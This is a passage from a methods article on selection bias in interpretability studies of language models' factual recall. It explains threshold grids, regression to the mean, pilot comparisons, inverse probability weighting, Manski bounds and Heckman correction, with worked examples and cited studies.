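| Correct answers only | 100% | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Wrong answers only | 0% | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The swaps worked less well on the wrong answers, but they tended to work best in the same places. A correlation ignores overall strength, so a pattern that was half as strong everywhere would still correlate perfectly with the original. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on the examples it gets wrong, and suggest that it may only narrowly miss the right output.

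The score of 0.71 is weak evidence of a shared mechanism by itself, because there are only two possible answers and many swaps give the predicted one by chance. In the main experiment, swapping randomly chosen parts of the hidden state scored about 0.50. The researchers' method scored as high as 0.69 on an untrained network, about the same as always giving the more common answer. The correlation of 0.84 is better evidence, because chance scores would not be expected to follow the same pattern across layers and positions.

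*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that researchers typically report interchange accuracy without an interval, as the researchers did here. If the 1,000 wrong examples gave 1,000 independent swaps, the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points, so sampling noise could not explain the 17-point difference between right and wrong answers.

Despite that difference, keeping only correct answers raised the score by just two points, because Alpaca got only 15% of the examples wrong. If only 5.5% had passed, as in the CounterFact test for GPT-2 XL, the same 17-point difference would have raised the score by about 16 points. Wu and colleagues had also restricted the distance between the two price limits to a range where Alpaca makes fewer errors, so even their wrong answers leave out some of the hardest cases.

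### Varying the threshold and the minimum group size together

After measuring the excluded facts, researchers can check whether the result depends on the confidence threshold and the minimum group size. They should vary the two together, because raising the threshold leaves fewer facts in each relation and pushes some relations below the minimum.

The grid below shows invented results for one model. Each cell gives the average normalised indirect effect over facts, its 95% interval, and the number of facts and relations.

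| Probability of the correct answer | No minimum | At least 10 facts per relation | At least 30 facts per relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, if it is the top token | 42% (37–47); 2,000 facts, 32 relations | 42% (36–48); 1,940 facts, 24 relations | 43% (36–50); 1,760 facts, 16 relations |
| At least 25% | 47% (42–52); 1,200 facts, 28 relations | 47% (40–54); 1,150 facts, 18 relations | 48% (39–57); 980 facts, 10 relations |
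| At least 50% | 53% (47–59); 600 facts, 22 relations | 53% (45–61); 540 facts, 11 relations | 54% (41–67); 420 facts, 5 relations |

With a threshold of 50%, raising the minimum to 30 barely changes the average, from 53% to 54%, but makes the interval about twice as wide because only five relations remain. The researchers could therefore show that the effect exceeds 45% with no minimum but not with a minimum of 30. Because this difference comes from the loss of precision, it would not be evidence of a smaller effect.

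The average rises from 42% with no minimum to 53% with a stricter threshold, and the interval is only slightly wider. The two intervals just touch, but comparing them is a misleading way to judge whether the difference could be chance, because all 600 facts in the smaller sample are also in the larger one.

The better comparison is between the 600 facts and the 1,400 that the threshold removed. Those 1,400 must average about 37%, since all 2,000 average 42%, so the two groups differ by about 16 points. The interval for this difference should come from resampling whole relations, because facts in the same relation tend to have similar effects.

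Researchers can also remove facts at random to see how far the average moves by chance. If effects vary between facts with a standard deviation of 40 points, 95% of random samples of 600 from these 2,000 facts would have averages within about 3 points of 42%. A rise of 11 points therefore reflects a real difference between the samples. Researchers would check the minimum group size in the same way, but by removing whole relations at random.

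Removing facts at random is just as useful when the result is a location, such as the layer where an effect peaks. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes to the input data or settings can produce very different circuits. If the peak also moves between layers when researchers drop facts at random, a similar move under a stricter threshold is weak evidence of a selection effect.

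Varying one rule at a time can also mislead, because one rule's effect can depend on another. In the grid, raising the threshold to 50% removes 10 of 32 relations with no minimum, but 11 of 16 with a minimum of 30. To separate the effect of losing relations from the threshold's other effects, researchers can calculate the average at every threshold for only the five relations that survive all the rules. If the average still rises, the loss of relations cannot be the whole explanation.

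Similar results in all nine cells of such a grid would not be independent confirmations, because the samples are nested and the 420 facts in the strictest cell appear in every one. If those facts are unusual, for instance because the model guesses many of them from names, they affect the result in every cell.

Lu and colleagues ran a small grid of this kind on Qwen3, combining five ways of splitting their 256 cases into selection and validation sets with five minimums for the number of cases in which an expert had to be active. They selected the same expert in all 25 combinations. This is good evidence that the choice did not depend on a particular split or minimum, but all 25 analyses used the same 256 facts.

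Their analysis with looser thresholds is a stronger check because it used mostly new facts. They measured how much more the chosen expert helped than other active experts in its layer, as a difference in logits:

| Model | Original validation cases | New cases under looser thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.400 (0.276 to 0.533) | 0.380 (0.259 to 0.509) |
| Mixtral | −0.175 (−0.284 to −0.072) | −0.128 (−0.280 to 0.014) |

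The result for Qwen3 hardly changed. For Mixtral, the new interval includes zero, but this doesn't show that the effect disappeared. The upper end moved by 0.086, and only a little over half of that came from the change in the estimate, with the rest coming from the wider interval. Neither interval allows for more than a tiny advantage, so the conclusion that Mixtral's chosen expert makes no distinctive contribution still holds.

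### Selecting on one wording and measuring on another

A fact may have a high probability partly because the model has learned it and partly because the wording of the prompt happens to raise the probability. If researchers use the same measurement to select high-probability facts and to report the result, the chance effect of the wording inflates the result. When they test the selected facts with another wording, the average tends to fall, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

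The size of the fall depends on reliability, the share of the variation between facts that is stable from one wording to another. If the two wordings have the same mean and spread over all facts, and scores on one have a straight-line relationship with scores on the other, then:

expected second score = overall mean + reliability × (selected mean − overall mean)

Suppose the correct answer has an average probability of 0.4 over all facts, the selected facts average 0.8, and the reliability is 0.6. The expected average for the selected facts on a second wording is 0.4 + 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.64. Their average would fall by 0.16 even if the model processed both wordings in the same way. The lower clean probability would usually reduce the measured effect too.

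Measuring the selected facts with a second wording removes the effect of luck, but researchers still need to measure the excluded facts. In this example, the selected facts started 0.40 above the overall mean. Luck accounts for 0.16 of that, and the other 0.24 reflects a lasting difference between the selected facts and the rest, which a second wording does not correct.

The fall may also be larger than the formula predicts. If the selected facts averaged 0.50 on the second wording instead of the predicted 0.64, regression to the mean would not explain the extra drop of 0.14. The model might be less accurate with that wording, or might process it differently. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) tested subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small with different prompt templates, and found that the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared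 almost no connections.

To tell whether the average fell because of regression to the mean or because one wording is harder, researchers can measure a random sample of all the facts on both wordings. This shows how reliable the scores are and whether one wording is harder overall. They can also select facts using the second wording and measure them with the first. If the average falls by a similar amount in both directions, regression to the mean is the likelier explanation. If it falls in only one direction, one wording is probably harder for the model.

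Noise in the experiment causes the same problem. A study that keeps only facts with a large total effect should use one draw of random noise to select the facts and new draws to measure the effect. Researchers also need separate data if they search for the best layer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) avoided choosing a layer by the outcome of an intervention because that would bias the later test.

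*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) used different datasets for selection and testing. To choose where to intervene in three small models, it scanned eight layers on 128 questions from MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test. It then settled on one layer for each of two prompt positions and tested those layers on 512 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test. This is stricter than splitting one dataset in two, because the chosen layers also have to work on another kind of question. But if the effect had vanished, it would have been hard to tell whether the original result was luck or the questions were too different.

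### Comparing a pilot with the full sample

Many studies begin with a pilot on a small part of the data. If researchers later run the full analysis, they can compare the two results to see how much the choice of pilot sample mattered.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) published such a comparison. They studied confident errors, which are wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. Preference training teaches a model to favour some answers over others, and they tested whether a modified form of it produces fewer confident errors than the standard form. The pilot set had 2,000 questions and prioritised frequently mentioned subjects. The full set had 22,267 questions.

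| | Pilot | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Confident errors before the extra training | 13.20% | 7.25% |
| Reduction from the modified method, epoch 1 | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Reduction, epoch 8 | 50.0% | 35.3% |
| Reduction, epoch 10 | 51.8% | 30.7% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The reductions compare the modified method with the standard one at the same epoch. (For some of the epochs in between, the paper's tables disagree. The paper also calls the starting model an unaligned base model, but its main results give that model a confident error rate of only 0.4%, so the 7.25% probably belongs to a version that had already had some training.)

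Chance cannot explain the difference in error rates. A random sample of 2,000 questions would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the pilot's error rate was 5.95 points too high, or about ten standard errors. The full set includes the pilot, and the error rate on the remaining questions is about 6.7%, roughly half the pilot's rate.

The modified method reduced confident errors in both the pilot and the full set, but at epoch 1 the reduction was nearly seven times as large in the pilot. Of the three stopping points, epoch 10 gave the largest reduction in the pilot, while epoch 8 did in the full set.

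The direction of the bias would have been hard to predict. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, which suggests that a pilot of well-known subjects should have had fewer. They attribute the pilot's higher rate partly to answer length. Answers averaged 3.2 tokens in the pilot and 4.5 in the full set, and longer answers are less likely to keep an average probability above 95%. They did not test this explanation by comparing answers of equal length.

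The study measured what models answer, not how they recall facts, but a causal study could make the same comparison with little extra work. Drawing the pilot at random from the candidate pool would help. If researchers instead use a convenient set of famous subjects, they can still find errors in their code, but they should not use the results to predict the size of the effect.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a change

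With this many checks, some results will differ by chance, and researchers could be tempted to explain away the inconvenient ones. They can prevent this by writing down beforehand what would count against their conclusion. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falsifiable claim about a model's mechanism needs clear criteria for success and failure.

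Each kind of conclusion needs its own rule. The margins in this example are invented, and researchers would set their own based on how large a difference matters for their question.

| Conclusion | Supported if | Contradicted if |
|---|---|---|
| Sign: repairing the layer helps on excluded facts too | The interval for the excluded facts is above zero | The interval is below zero |
| Size: the retained average describes the whole pool | The interval for the selection gap lies within 20% of the retained average | The interval lies entirely outside that range |
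| Ranking: the layer matters more in model A than in model B | The interval for A's lead over the whole pool is above zero | The interval is below zero |
| Layer: the effect peaks at layer 15 | No other layer could plausibly beat layer 15 by more than 1 point on the excluded facts | Another layer beats it by clearly more than 1 point |

Any other result is undetermined. If the interval for the excluded facts runs from −3 to 5 points, the researchers cannot tell whether the layer helps on them and need more facts. If it runs from −0.1 to 0.1 points, they can conclude that the effect is close to zero. They should therefore also decide in advance on the smallest effect they care about.

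The rule for layers allows a small margin because neighbouring layers often have similar effects. When Lu and colleagues searched for the most important layer in Mixtral, they chose layer 19 on the selection cases, but layer 21 scored slightly higher on the validation cases (0.496 against 0.457). A rule that required exactly the same layer would have counted this as a failure. They describe layer 19 as part of a broader band of middle layers. In Qwen3, layer 44 came first on both sets and led the next layer by 0.309 on the validation cases, which supports a much more precise claim.

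In *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, Cao and Wang (2026) used fixed rules to judge whether small language models use particular internal representations when they convert sentences into logical form. They set the rules using control models, before interpreting the results for the models they wanted to study. The verdict is "undetermined" if too much evidence is missing, if the best-supported verdict leads the next by no more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, or if the required checks fail or conflict. The main verdicts stayed the same under 487 settings of the rules that were compatible with the controls.

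Cao and Wang also applied their rules to 41 cases in which they already knew whether the model used the representation. With the rules, they identified all seven cases of real use and wrongly found use in 1 of the other 34. When they instead assumed that a model uses any information they could read from its hidden states, they wrongly found use in 13 of the 34. However, the rules left 6 of the 41 cases undetermined.

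Researchers can reduce the number of undetermined results by planning for enough power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. *What Would Falsify It?* set a target of 0.90 in its protocol and reported that one of its four models, Qwen3-8B, reached only 0.86. In a study of factual recall, the power calculation should cover the excluded facts as well as the retained ones. Effects on the excluded facts are often smaller, so a sample large enough to detect an effect on correct answers may be too small to detect one on wrong answers.

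## Weighting and bounds when excluded facts cannot be measured

Tracing a random sample of the excluded facts is the most direct way to find the selection gap, but it is not always possible. Researchers reanalysing a published study may have results only for the retained facts, and the company that made the model may have withdrawn it. In that case, they can adjust the average for the retained facts or calculate how far it could be from the population average.

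In other studies, such as those of which layers take part in successful recall, the measure has no clear meaning when the model is wrong. Adjusting for the missing results would estimate the effect each excluded fact would have had if the model had recalled it correctly, which researchers rarely want to know. It usually makes more sense to narrow the target population to the facts the model recalls correctly, and to say so in the conclusion.

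### Inverse probability weighting

Inverse probability weighting gives more weight to the kinds of fact that the selection rule tends to remove. It has four steps:

1. Choose features that are available for every fact in the candidate pool, such as popularity, relation or answer length.
2. Estimate each retained fact's chance of passing the selection rule, for example from the share of similar facts that passed.
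3. Give each retained fact a weight of 1 divided by that chance.
4. Multiply each result by its weight, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the weights.

With w for the weight and Y for the result, and both sums taken over the retained facts:

weighted average = Σ(w × Y) / Σw

In the earlier example of popular and rare facts, the population average was 0.42 but the retained average was 0.518. The weights are:

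| | Pool | Retained | Chance of passing | Weight | Sum of weights | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 400 | 320 | 80% | 1.25 | 400 | 0.6 |
| Rare | 600 | 120 | 20% | 5 | 600 | 0.3 |

Each retained rare fact represents itself and four excluded ones. The weighted average is (400 × 0.6 + 600 × 0.3) / 1,000 = 0.42, which eliminates the gap.

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because a few facts can count for a lot. The effective sample size shows how much precision is lost:

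effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (320 × 1.25² + 120 × 5²), or about 286. The 440 retained facts therefore estimate the average about as precisely as 286 equally weighted facts would, if results vary equally among popular and rare facts. If only 2% of the rare facts had passed, the study would have 12 of them, each with a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 33. One faulty measurement among those 12 would affect the average as much as 40 among the popular facts.

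### When weighting fails

Weighting works only if the retained facts in each stratum are representative of the excluded ones. This holds in the example because every rare fact has the same effect.

Suppose instead that the average effect for rare facts is still 0.3, but the 120 retained ones are those the model can guess from a name, and repairing the layer has an effect of only 0.1 on them. The unweighted retained average is then about 0.46 and the weighted average is 0.30. The population average is still 0.42, so weighting has replaced an overestimate of 0.04 with an underestimate of 0.12, and a researcher could not detect this from the retained results.

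Dividing the rare facts by whether they contain a surface cue would help if some of the retained ones had no cue. Here none do, so a rare fact without a cue has no chance of being retained, and its weight would be 1 divided by zero. Weighting cannot recover a stratum with no retained facts. The same problem occurs when a single-token rule removes every longer answer or a minimum group size removes a whole relation. Researchers can drop the stratum from the target population, or they can assume that it resembles another stratum, in which case its result depends entirely on that assumption.

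Weighting is especially difficult under a strict confidence threshold. Suppose a rule keeps exactly the facts with a clean probability of at least 50%. Stratifying by clean probability would make retained and excluded facts comparable in principle, but the strata below 50% would contain no retained facts. Stratifying by popularity might leave some retained facts in every stratum, but within each stratum they would still be the ones the model is more confident about.

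### Weighting checked against direct measurement

Pan and Pan could check how well weighting works because they had measured compliance on every arithmetic problem. They took the 515 problems that GLM-5.3 had answered correctly and weighted them by the number of operations that could be edited. In one version, they estimated the chance of a correct answer with a logistic curve:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.954 − 0.181 × operations)))

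This gives weights from about 1.5 for one operation to 3.8 for eleven. The other version uses the actual accuracy at each number of operations.

| Estimate of compliance over all 1,000 problems | Result | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, unweighted | 58.1% | – |
| Correct answers, weighted with the logistic curve | 56.4% | 23% |
| Correct answers, weighted by actual accuracy | 55.5% | 34% |
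| All problems, measured directly | 50.7% | 100% |

The effective sample size with the logistic curve was 472, so weighting reduced precision only slightly, yet the estimate was still 5.7 percentage points too high. A large effective sample size is therefore not evidence that weighting has removed the bias. The gap remained because problems with the same number of operations still differed. Among those with eight operations, GLM-5.3 complied on 50.0% of the ones it had answered correctly but on 41.5% of all of them.

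Weighting by actual accuracy removed 34% of the gap, less than the 42.8% that the covariance split attributed to differences between operation counts. Both calculations leave the gaps within each operation count, but the covariance split averages them over the correct answers, which gives 4.2 points, while weighting averages them over all problems, which gives 4.8. The weighted average is higher because the largest gaps were on problems with many operations, which GLM-5.3 got wrong more often.

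The experiment shows that weighting by a feature that seems sensible can leave most of the gap in place, and that researchers without results for the excluded cases could not tell. It does not establish how well weighting by popularity would work for factual recall.

### Worst-case bounds

Researchers who do not want to assume that retained facts resemble excluded ones can calculate the lowest and highest values the population average could have. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, showed that this requires only a known minimum and maximum for the result. If r is the share of facts retained:

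lowest average = r × retained average + (1 − r) × minimum

highest average = r × retained average + (1 − r) × maximum

Suppose each fact's effect must lie between 0 and 1, and the 44% of facts retained have an average effect of 0.518. The population average is lowest if every excluded fact has an effect of 0, which gives 0.44 × 0.518 = 0.228. It is highest if every excluded fact has an effect of 1, which gives 0.228 + 0.56 = 0.788.

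Manski applied the method to a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Its researchers interviewed 106 men in December 1985 and tried to find them again six months later. They found 64, of whom 21 had a home. The share of all 106 men with a home was therefore between 20%, if none of the missing 42 had one, and 59%, if all of them did.

The width of the bounds is the share of facts excluded multiplied by the range of possible results. Collecting more facts under the same rule does not narrow the bounds. If only 5.5% of facts pass, as in the GPT-2 XL test on CounterFact, the bounds cover 94.5% of the possible range and are almost useless.

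Bounds at least reflect what the data can show. Using only the correct answers, the bounds for GLM-5.3's compliance over all 1,000 problems would be 29.9% and 78.4%. The directly measured rate of 50.7% lies between them, while both weighted estimates were off by about five points or more.

The range of possible results depends on the measure. If researchers cap normalised effects at −1 and 1, the lower bound in the example falls from 0.228 to −0.332. Without a cap, normalised effects have no minimum or maximum, so their average has no bounds. Researchers can still use Manski's method to bound the share of facts whose effect is at least a given size. In the example, 320 retained facts have an effect of at least 0.5 and 560 facts are unmeasured, so between 32% and 88% of the facts in the pool have an effect that large.

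Comparing models is harder than bounding one model's average, because the widths of the two sets of bounds add up. In the earlier example, the larger model retained 680 facts with an average effect of 0.441, which gives bounds of 0.300 and 0.620. Its population average could therefore be anywhere from 0.488 below the first model's to 0.392 above it, so the bounds alone do not determine which model has the higher average. The true difference in this example was zero.

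### Narrowing the bounds

A defensible assumption about the excluded facts can make the bounds much narrower. If the excluded facts do not have a larger average effect than the retained facts, the upper bound in the example falls from 0.788 to 0.518. If this also holds separately for popular and rare facts, the upper bound falls to 0.42, the weighted average.

Whether the assumption is defensible depends on the part of the model under study. Park and Jo found higher peaks for the most confident facts, which supports the assumption at the last subject token. Saynova and colleagues found larger effects for low-probability predictions at the last prompt token, so the assumption could easily be wrong there.

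For raw effects, the selection rule can bound the effects of the excluded facts. Suppose researchers exclude every fact with a clean probability below 10%, and the 44% they retain have an average indirect effect of 20 percentage points. If a repair never takes the probability above its clean value or below its corrupted value, each excluded fact has an effect between 0 and 10 points, and the population average is between 8.8 and 14.4 points. Researchers can check how often repairs violate this assumption on the retained facts, although the excluded ones may behave differently.

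Another approach is to start from the conclusion and find the average among excluded facts that would overturn it:

break-even average = (critical value − r × retained average) / (1 − r)

For the claim that the population average in the example exceeds 0.4, the break-even value for the excluded facts' average is (0.4 − 0.228) / 0.56, or about 0.31. The retained rare facts average 0.30, so the claim would fail if all the excluded facts resembled them. It holds in the example only because some excluded facts are popular. The claim that the average is above zero is much safer, since the excluded facts would have to average below −0.41 for it to be false.

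### Heckman's two-equation model

Weighting corrects for features that researchers can measure. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977; published in *Econometrica* in 1979) proposed a way to correct for unmeasured ones as well. Heckman studied 1,735 married women in the US, 812 of whom had worked in 1966. Wages were available only for the women who worked, and the unmeasured factors that led them to work might also have affected their pay.

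Applied to factual recall, the model has one equation for selection and one for the result:

S* = a + bZ + u, and the fact is retained if S* > 0

Y = c + dX + e

Here Z and X stand for measured features of the fact, and u and e for everything unmeasured. If u and e are correlated, retained facts have unusual values of e, and their average result is biased. Heckman assumed that u and e follow a joint normal distribution, which gives:

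average Y among retained facts = c + dX + ρσλ

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between u and e, σ is the standard deviation of e, and λ depends only on the chance of retention. λ is about 0.35 for a fact with an 80% chance of retention and 1.40 for one with a 20% chance. If ρ is 0.5 and σ is 0.2 (invented values), the average over retained facts is too high by 0.035 for facts like the popular ones and by 0.14 for facts like the rare ones.

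Researchers use all the facts, retained and excluded, to estimate each fact's chance of being retained and calculate λ. They then fit the second equation to the retained facts, with λ as an extra variable, and use c and d to predict the average over the whole pool. In his own data, Heckman found strong evidence of selection bias in estimates of women's working hours but little in estimates of their wages.

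For reliable estimates, Z should include a variable that affects whether a fact is retained but has no other connection to its result. Without one, the correction depends entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution. Using simulated data in *Sample Selection Models in R*, Toomet and Henningsen (2008) obtained a standard error of 0.16 for a slope with such a variable and 0.45 without one. When they replaced the normal distribution with a skewed one in a related model with two outcomes, an intercept that should have been 0 was estimated at −0.71, with a standard error of only 0.04, even though a suitable variable was available.

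Features of a prompt rarely meet the requirement. Rewording a prompt can change whether the model answers correctly, but it also changes the hidden states that the experiment measures. A longer subject name may be harder to recall, but it also gives researchers more tokens to corrupt. A fact whose answer has many accepted names is more likely to pass a text search, but such answers are probably also better known.

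Researchers could create a suitable variable by giving a random half of the facts a stricter test and then tracing all the retained facts with the same prompt. But researchers who can run that experiment can usually trace the excluded facts too. The normal distribution also fits capped normalised effects poorly, because they can cluster at −1 and 1.

Lee (2005), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, faced a similar problem in a randomised trial of Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. Wages could be observed only for participants with jobs, and every variable that predicted employment could plausibly affect wages too. Lee therefore calculated bounds on the programme's effect on wages after four years, which in the worst case ranged from −74% to +80%.

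Lee narrowed this range to between −2% and +9% by assuming that the programme changed people's employment in only one direction. He estimated how many extra people it had brought into work, then removed that many from either the top or bottom of the wage distribution. Researchers comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can more simply use only the facts that both versions answer correctly.

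### When causal assumptions permit recovery

Bareinboim and Pearl (2012) point out in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* that controlling the intervention, even by randomising it, cannot remove selection bias. Whether researchers can recover a population result depends on why some cases are missing. They can set out their assumptions in a causal diagram, with arrows showing which variables influence each other and which influence selection.

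Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, proved when such a diagram permits recovery without any assumption about the shape of a distribution. Researchers can recover the distribution of an outcome Y given a variable X from the selected data alone if, and only if, Y is independent of selection once X is fixed. If the outcome influences selection, they cannot recover this distribution, however many cases they collect. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) considers a model of women's labour supply like Heckman's and likewise finds no way to control for selection without stronger assumptions about functional form.

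Data on the whole population can help. He, Wang and Li (2025), in *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic*, give a version for experiments. If the result of an intervention is independent of selection once some features Z are fixed, then:

population result = Σ (result among retained cases with Z = z) × (share of the population with Z = z)

For the popular and rare facts, this gives the same 0.42 as weighting. The condition holds if popularity alone influences both retention and the size of the effect, but fails if the model's use of surface cues also influences both and the researchers have not measured it.

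Reweighting cannot correct for selecting facts by the result itself. For example, Lu and colleagues' second threshold removed every fact on which corruption had a small effect, so no reweighting of the remaining facts could recover the average effect over the whole pool.

Some comparisons can still be estimated under a milder form of this selection. Suppose facts with large effects are more likely to be retained, but facts with small effects still have some chance, and nothing else influences retention. Bareinboim and colleagues note that an odds ratio is recoverable in this case. Researchers could therefore estimate how much higher the odds of a large effect are for popular facts than for rare ones, but not the share of facts with a large effect.
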